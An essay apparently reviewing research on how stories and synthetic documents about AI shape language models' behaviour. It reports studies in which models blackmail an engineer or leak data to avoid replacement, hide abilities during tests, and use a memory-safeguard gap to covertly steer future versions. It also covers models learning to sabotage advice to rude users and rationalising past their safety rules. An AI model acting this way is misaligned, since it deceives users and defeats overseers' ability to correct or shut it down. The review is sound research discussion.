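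### Adding and removing talk about AI

Tice and colleagues compared a model trained on ordinary web text with their filtered model and with two that were also trained on synthetic documents about high-stakes choices. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, with instructions to make the bad action tempting rather than cartoonishly evil. One question could come from a story about a hidden guardian. In it, an AI adviser has calculated that a policy would do the most good overall, but the policy overrides people's rights. The misaligned choice is to recommend the policy while drawing attention away from those rights, and the aligned choice is to explain the conflict and let people decide.

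The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned anything more general than what an AI did in one particular case. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning. For the figures after fine-tuning, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

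| Training data | Covered, before | Held out, before | Covered, after | Held out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
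| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score 50 per cent, the same as one that answered at random. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one answer position more than the other models did, which pulls its score towards 50, so its 45 per cent is poor evidence that it expected AIs to behave badly nearly half the time.

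The rise to 51 per cent is also weak evidence, especially as there was no rise at all on the held-out questions. The models that got the misaligned examples late are much stronger evidence, because they chose the bad action 60 to 74 per cent of the time, even in situations that no document covered. Text about AIs behaving badly can evidently make a model expect an AI to behave badly.

Adding good examples cut misaligned choices to 9 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for filtering out bad ones. However, each figure comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips.

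### Whether the documents condemn the act

The prompt for generating the documents called for the AI's reasons but not for a judgment. The misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues picked at random for their appendix vary considerably in tone.

A textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities during a test presents the case as a warning and states that it does not endorse deception. A mock safety paper about a monitor that passes dangerous code as safe attributes this to badly designed incentives and discusses safeguards. In a passage from a thriller, an AI named Nysa also hides her abilities, but the narrator explains sympathetically that she wants to go on being useful. The synopsis of an invented film, *The Quiet Signal*, leaves the audience to decide whether an AI was right to withhold some of its reasoning.

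One document, a lecture transcript, describes something very close to covert steering. An AI finds a gap in the safeguards on its long-term memory. Without telling its developers, it uses the gap to influence its future versions in ways it considers beneficial. The lecturer explains at length why this made sense to the AI.

The experiment can't show whether condemnation protects a model, because the researchers never compared documents that condemn bad behavior with documents that approve of it. In many of the aligned documents, though, the AI considers the bad action and then rejects it, so describing covert steering is apparently harmless, or even useful, when the AI in the text decides against it. In a story like this, the system could notice how easily it could hide Owen's applications for night work, then tell him about its prediction instead.

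### A surprising result after fine-tuning

Oddly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout behaved better (21 per cent in the table) than the model trained on none (34 per cent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text. If so, a model trained on many stories about tyrannical machines may be easier to train not to act like them.

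When the examples came late, the result reversed, and the figure was 42 or 43 per cent. Those models were trained on only about a tenth as many misaligned documents, so the number of documents can't explain why they turned out worse. Timing is the obvious explanation, but nobody knows how it would have this effect. The model that got the examples throughout improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on them, and the researchers found no fault in their set-up that would explain the improvement.

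Models see most science fiction during pretraining, mixed with other text, which is more like the condition with the reassuring result. Adding a batch of cautionary tales at the end of training would be closer to the condition with the worrying result. Better fine-tuning could change both results, since the safety examples in this experiment were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power.

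### Changing only the narration

Stories without AI characters can also affect an assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned chat models on short stories in which one person helps another. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the model supplied it, so the data included no direct instructions on how the model should behave in its own conversations.

In one experiment, the researchers had one model generate the dialogue and another add different narration around it. In one set of stories, a character helps a colleague with a spreadsheet. Her advice is equally good in every version, but in some her hands are on the keyboard before he has finished asking, while in others her fingers stop in mid-air. She never says how she feels about spreadsheets, and the researchers discarded any story whose narration stated it. Other stories give the same kind of character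 the opposite attitude toward comforting someone in distress from the one she has toward spreadsheets.

The researchers trained copies of Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese chat model, on 4,000 stories of each kind, then asked each copy to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. The copy trained on neutral stories chose the spreadsheet 43 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the copy trained on stories whose helper seemed to like spreadsheets and 16 per cent for the copy trained on stories whose helper seemed to dislike them. The effect spread to tasks that the stories never mentioned. The copy trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting films or books 61 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the copy trained on helpers who seemed to dislike spreadsheets.

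This is close to a test of a telling cue, because only the narration differs. But a hand that stops over a keyboard is an event, and evidence of what the character wants. The equivalent for Owen would be one system that hides his applications eagerly and another that hides them reluctantly, and readers could reasonably judge those two differently. A purer test would keep the system's attitude the same and change only the narrator's attitude to the system. A model could plausibly pick up on that too, since the model in the spreadsheet experiment learned a preference that nobody in the stories had stated.

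In another experiment in the paper, the researchers generated stories in which a helper gives good advice until the other person insults her, then slips in harmful advice while staying friendly. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which contained this sabotage. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without the sabotage stories, the figure for rude users was below 1 per cent.

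### The affinity effect

The researchers also tested which characters an assistant copies most by giving different characters harmless quirks and looking for those quirks in the trained model. In half of one set of 8,000 stories, the main character is kind and helpful, and may start talking about bees when someone tells her not to do something. In the other half, the main character is dismissive and may talk about crows instead. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

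The assistant copied the helpful character's quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, meaning that an assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. The gap was smaller when both characters were polite, with the assistant copying the quirk of the one giving help in about 30 per cent of conversations and that of the one asking for it in about 20 per cent.

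But the model had learned both quirks. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's quirk. A persona that the model rarely plays can therefore have habits that nobody sees in ordinary use.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a similar pattern using system messages instead of stories. They trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system messages, on habits such as mentioning goblins or praising the user. A habit that a model learned as "a helpful assistant" usually appeared under other messages too. The further a message moved the model from its default persona, the more the habit was limited to that message. The correlation was 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other.

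They also tested whether closeness to the default persona was the cause. They first trained a model to answer under a playful message much as it normally would, then taught it flattery under that message. When they skipped the first step, flattery was 26 percentage points more common under the playful message than elsewhere, but including it reduced the difference to less than 6 points.

### Which guardians resemble an assistant

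ARIIA, Samaritan and Rehoboam are not much like chat assistants. ARIIA gives orders by phone and threatens a child, Samaritan speaks through a boy who promises to destroy people, and Rehoboam hardly speaks at all. If the affinity effect applies to them, a model trained on their stories should adopt their behavior less than it would adopt that of a polite and knowledgeable adviser.

The guardians most like an assistant are probably the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which give excellent advice and quietly adjust it for people who oppose them. The helper in the sabotage stories is similar, since she is useful to everyone until someone turns against her. A developer worried about covert steering might have more to fear from Asimov's gentle story than from *Eagle Eye*.

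It may also matter which character delivers the verdict. *Story Imprinting* tested this with stories in which one character argues for putting future generations first and another for helping people alive today. Some characters had a sweatshirt or mug from an elite university, and others had one from a less famous university. After training on stories in which the characters with elite-university items argued for the future, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 54.8 per cent of open questions about moral priorities, compared with 27.5 per cent when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

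Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot expert, approves of covert steering, while Caleb, a construction worker and petty criminal, rejects it. If the university result applies here, a model might give Calvin's opinion more weight simply because of who she is.

These inferences go far beyond the experiments, which used stories about mugs. The training stories had almost no plot, and the effects were sometimes much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with other text. It is also unclear whether a machine character counts as more like an assistant than a human character does. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs affected the assistant no more than stories about people did.

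The affinity effect doesn't rule out another risk. If a company uses a chat model to allocate jobs and gives it a cold, commanding system message, the model may behave more like ARIIA than it ever does as an ordinary assistant. The quirk about crows appeared in a similar way, when researchers asked for a dismissive persona.

### Why the story says the conduct is wrong

Two stories could both end with people switching off Owen's careers system, one because it was secretive and the other because its predictions were wrong. A model might learn something different from each. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen in a simpler case involving cheese.

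They wrote two specifications for a model that likes some cheeses more than others, preferring cream cheese to Brie, for example. One explained its taste by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. The experiment then had three steps:

1. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on synthetic documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second.
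2. They fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.
3. They asked both copies about subjects that had nothing to do with cheese.

The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Both were trained on the same examples of behaviour, so the difference came from the reasons in the earlier documents.

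The verdict on ARIIA fits at least as many principles as a preference for cream cheese does. A model could learn from *Eagle Eye* that an AI shouldn't kill, that it shouldn't defy its superiors, or that the government shouldn't build such machines. Only the last lesson would rule out a system that obeys its owner and secretly hides Owen's applications, and only because nobody would have built it. *Westworld* is a little clearer, since Caleb says he erases Rehoboam because people deserve a choice. However, a few lines of dialogue are far less explicit than a large set of documents written to explain a principle.

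Li and colleagues also put models in charge of a company's email and let them discover that the company might replace them. The models could then do something harmful to prevent it, such as leaking data. Qwen2.5-32B did so 68 per cent of the time at first. After training on documents that explained why a model shouldn't cling to its own existence, followed by examples of good behaviour, it did so 5 per cent of the time. For a related model, the rate fell from 54 to 7 per cent. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

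### Rules with and without reasons

Developers face a version of the same problem when they write down how a model should behave. According to Li and colleagues, some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude reflect two views on whether to give a model clear rules or to give it values and good judgment that it can apply to new situations.

Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third split them into many detailed subrules. Both the explanations and the subrules made models behave better in the email tests than the bare rules did.

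Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act, much as ARIIA uses the Declaration of Independence to justify killing the president. The explanations were particularly helpful in reducing this. Qwen2.5-32B did it 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

For covert steering, a rule given without its reason might be "Never manipulate users". A model could follow it literally while hiding Owen's applications, because on Joseph Raz's account, removing someone's options isn't manipulation. It might also treat Owen as outside the rule, since the employers are the system's users. A model given the reason for the rule, that people should be able to see and contest what is shaping their lives, would be less likely to interpret it so narrowly. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues didn't test this rule, but it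 fits their results.

### Anthropic's account of science fiction

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional test. In one version, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it, and finds emails about his affair. Some models reasoned, as ARIIA might have, that they had to threaten him because they couldn't serve American interests once they were gone.

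*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation of Claude's behavior in the test. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act for itself. Claude treated the test prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. Kutasov and colleagues think these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

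The researchers' main evidence is that training on better stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. They generated fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, none of it specifically about blackmail, and trained a model on it before the usual fine-tuning. In a larger experiment, combining stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly stepping out of its trained character.

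These findings fit the explanation but don't establish that science fiction was the cause. Good stories could make up for almost any gap in training, so they could help whatever the cause was. The effect of the name shows only that the safety training was tied to Claude, not where the other behaviour came from.

Stories about humans are an obvious alternative. People in novels and news reports often blackmail each other, and *Story Imprinting* found that human characters can influence an assistant too. It also cites a 2023 study in which Roger Grosse and colleagues identified the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in the desert.

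The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues supports part of Anthropic's account, since removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices. But their filter removed much more than fiction. To test the role of science fiction, someone would have to remove only the stories.

### Which features of good stories matter

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories about an AI with good "mental health", which sets boundaries, handles criticism of itself and stays calm in difficult conversations. The narration describes the AI's inner life and the reasons for its decisions. Adding these stories to the earlier documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers say they do not know why the stories work. They believe the psychological content matters, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

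Tice and colleagues also tested two collections of fiction, and both did much worse than the short documents about high-stakes choices. One contained 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Their experiments on good examples used some of the hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs curated by a project called Hyperstition.

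The two teams' results may not conflict. The short documents closely matched the test questions, so almost any fiction would have seemed less effective by comparison. Most of a novel is also about scenery, plot and other characters, while Anthropic's stories concentrated on how the AI makes decisions. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be too small to learn from Huck's companion how to behave when a company wants to replace it.

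Anthropic's other experiments suggest that it is important for training examples to explain the AI's reasons. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, but misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully, it fell to about 3 per cent.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI faced no temptation produced the same improvement. In these conversations, a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer. After this training, one model in the blackmail test refused to threaten Kyle. It reasoned that an AI willing to do so is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down".

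### What a cautionary tale might teach

That last result bears directly on the dispute over cautionary tales. Pessimists fear that a model trained on them will learn to predict that AIs will be tyrants, while optimists think it will learn the moral.

Some invented figures illustrate the fear. Suppose a model reads 100 stories in which an AI controls people's jobs. In 80 of them the AI secretly steers people, and all 80 stories condemn it. When the model predicts what the AI in another such story will do, it should give covert steering a probability of about 80 per cent. The condemnation doesn't lower that figure, because it comes after the act.

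But developers have trained the assistant to play a helpful and honest character, not just the next AI in a story, and a model trained on 80 condemnations has learned what such a character wouldn't do. The advice experiment shows that this kind of knowledge can affect conduct. The model learned to tell other people what would be right and why, and then behaved better itself. However, it gave that advice as an assistant. In a story, Caleb or a grieving mother gives the verdict, and the affinity effect suggests that a model may learn less from them.

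The experiment by Tice and colleagues does not clearly support either side. Examples of bad behaviour late in training made their models worse, as the pessimists would predict, but examples throughout training left the fine-tuned model better than the baseline. The documents also mixed warnings with sympathetic portraits, so the stories' moral was too unclear to test.

Owen's story could provide a fairer test. Researchers could write several thousand versions with different people and jobs, train copies of a model on them, and put each copy in charge of job applications, with the power to hide some of them. The table shows how each copy should behave compared with one trained on unrelated stories.

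| Training stories | If the moral matters more | If the example matters more |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers Owen, and the narrator condemns it | Less covert steering | More covert steering |
| The system steers Owen, and the narrator approves | More covert steering | More covert steering |
| The system considers steering Owen but tells him instead | Less covert steering | Less covert steering |

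The two views predict different results only for the condemning stories. The condemning and approving versions would need identical events and identical words from the system, and their narrators would need to be equally well educated and polite. It would also help to add the stories early in training for some copies of the model and late for others, since timing reversed the result for Tice and colleagues.

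Researchers should also ask each copy whether covert steering is wrong. If a copy trained on stories that condemn covert steering called it wrong but still hid the applications, that would be the clearest evidence yet for the pessimists' view. A developer who wanted to be safe under either view could use the third kind of story, in which the system could steer Owen in secret but tells him the truth.
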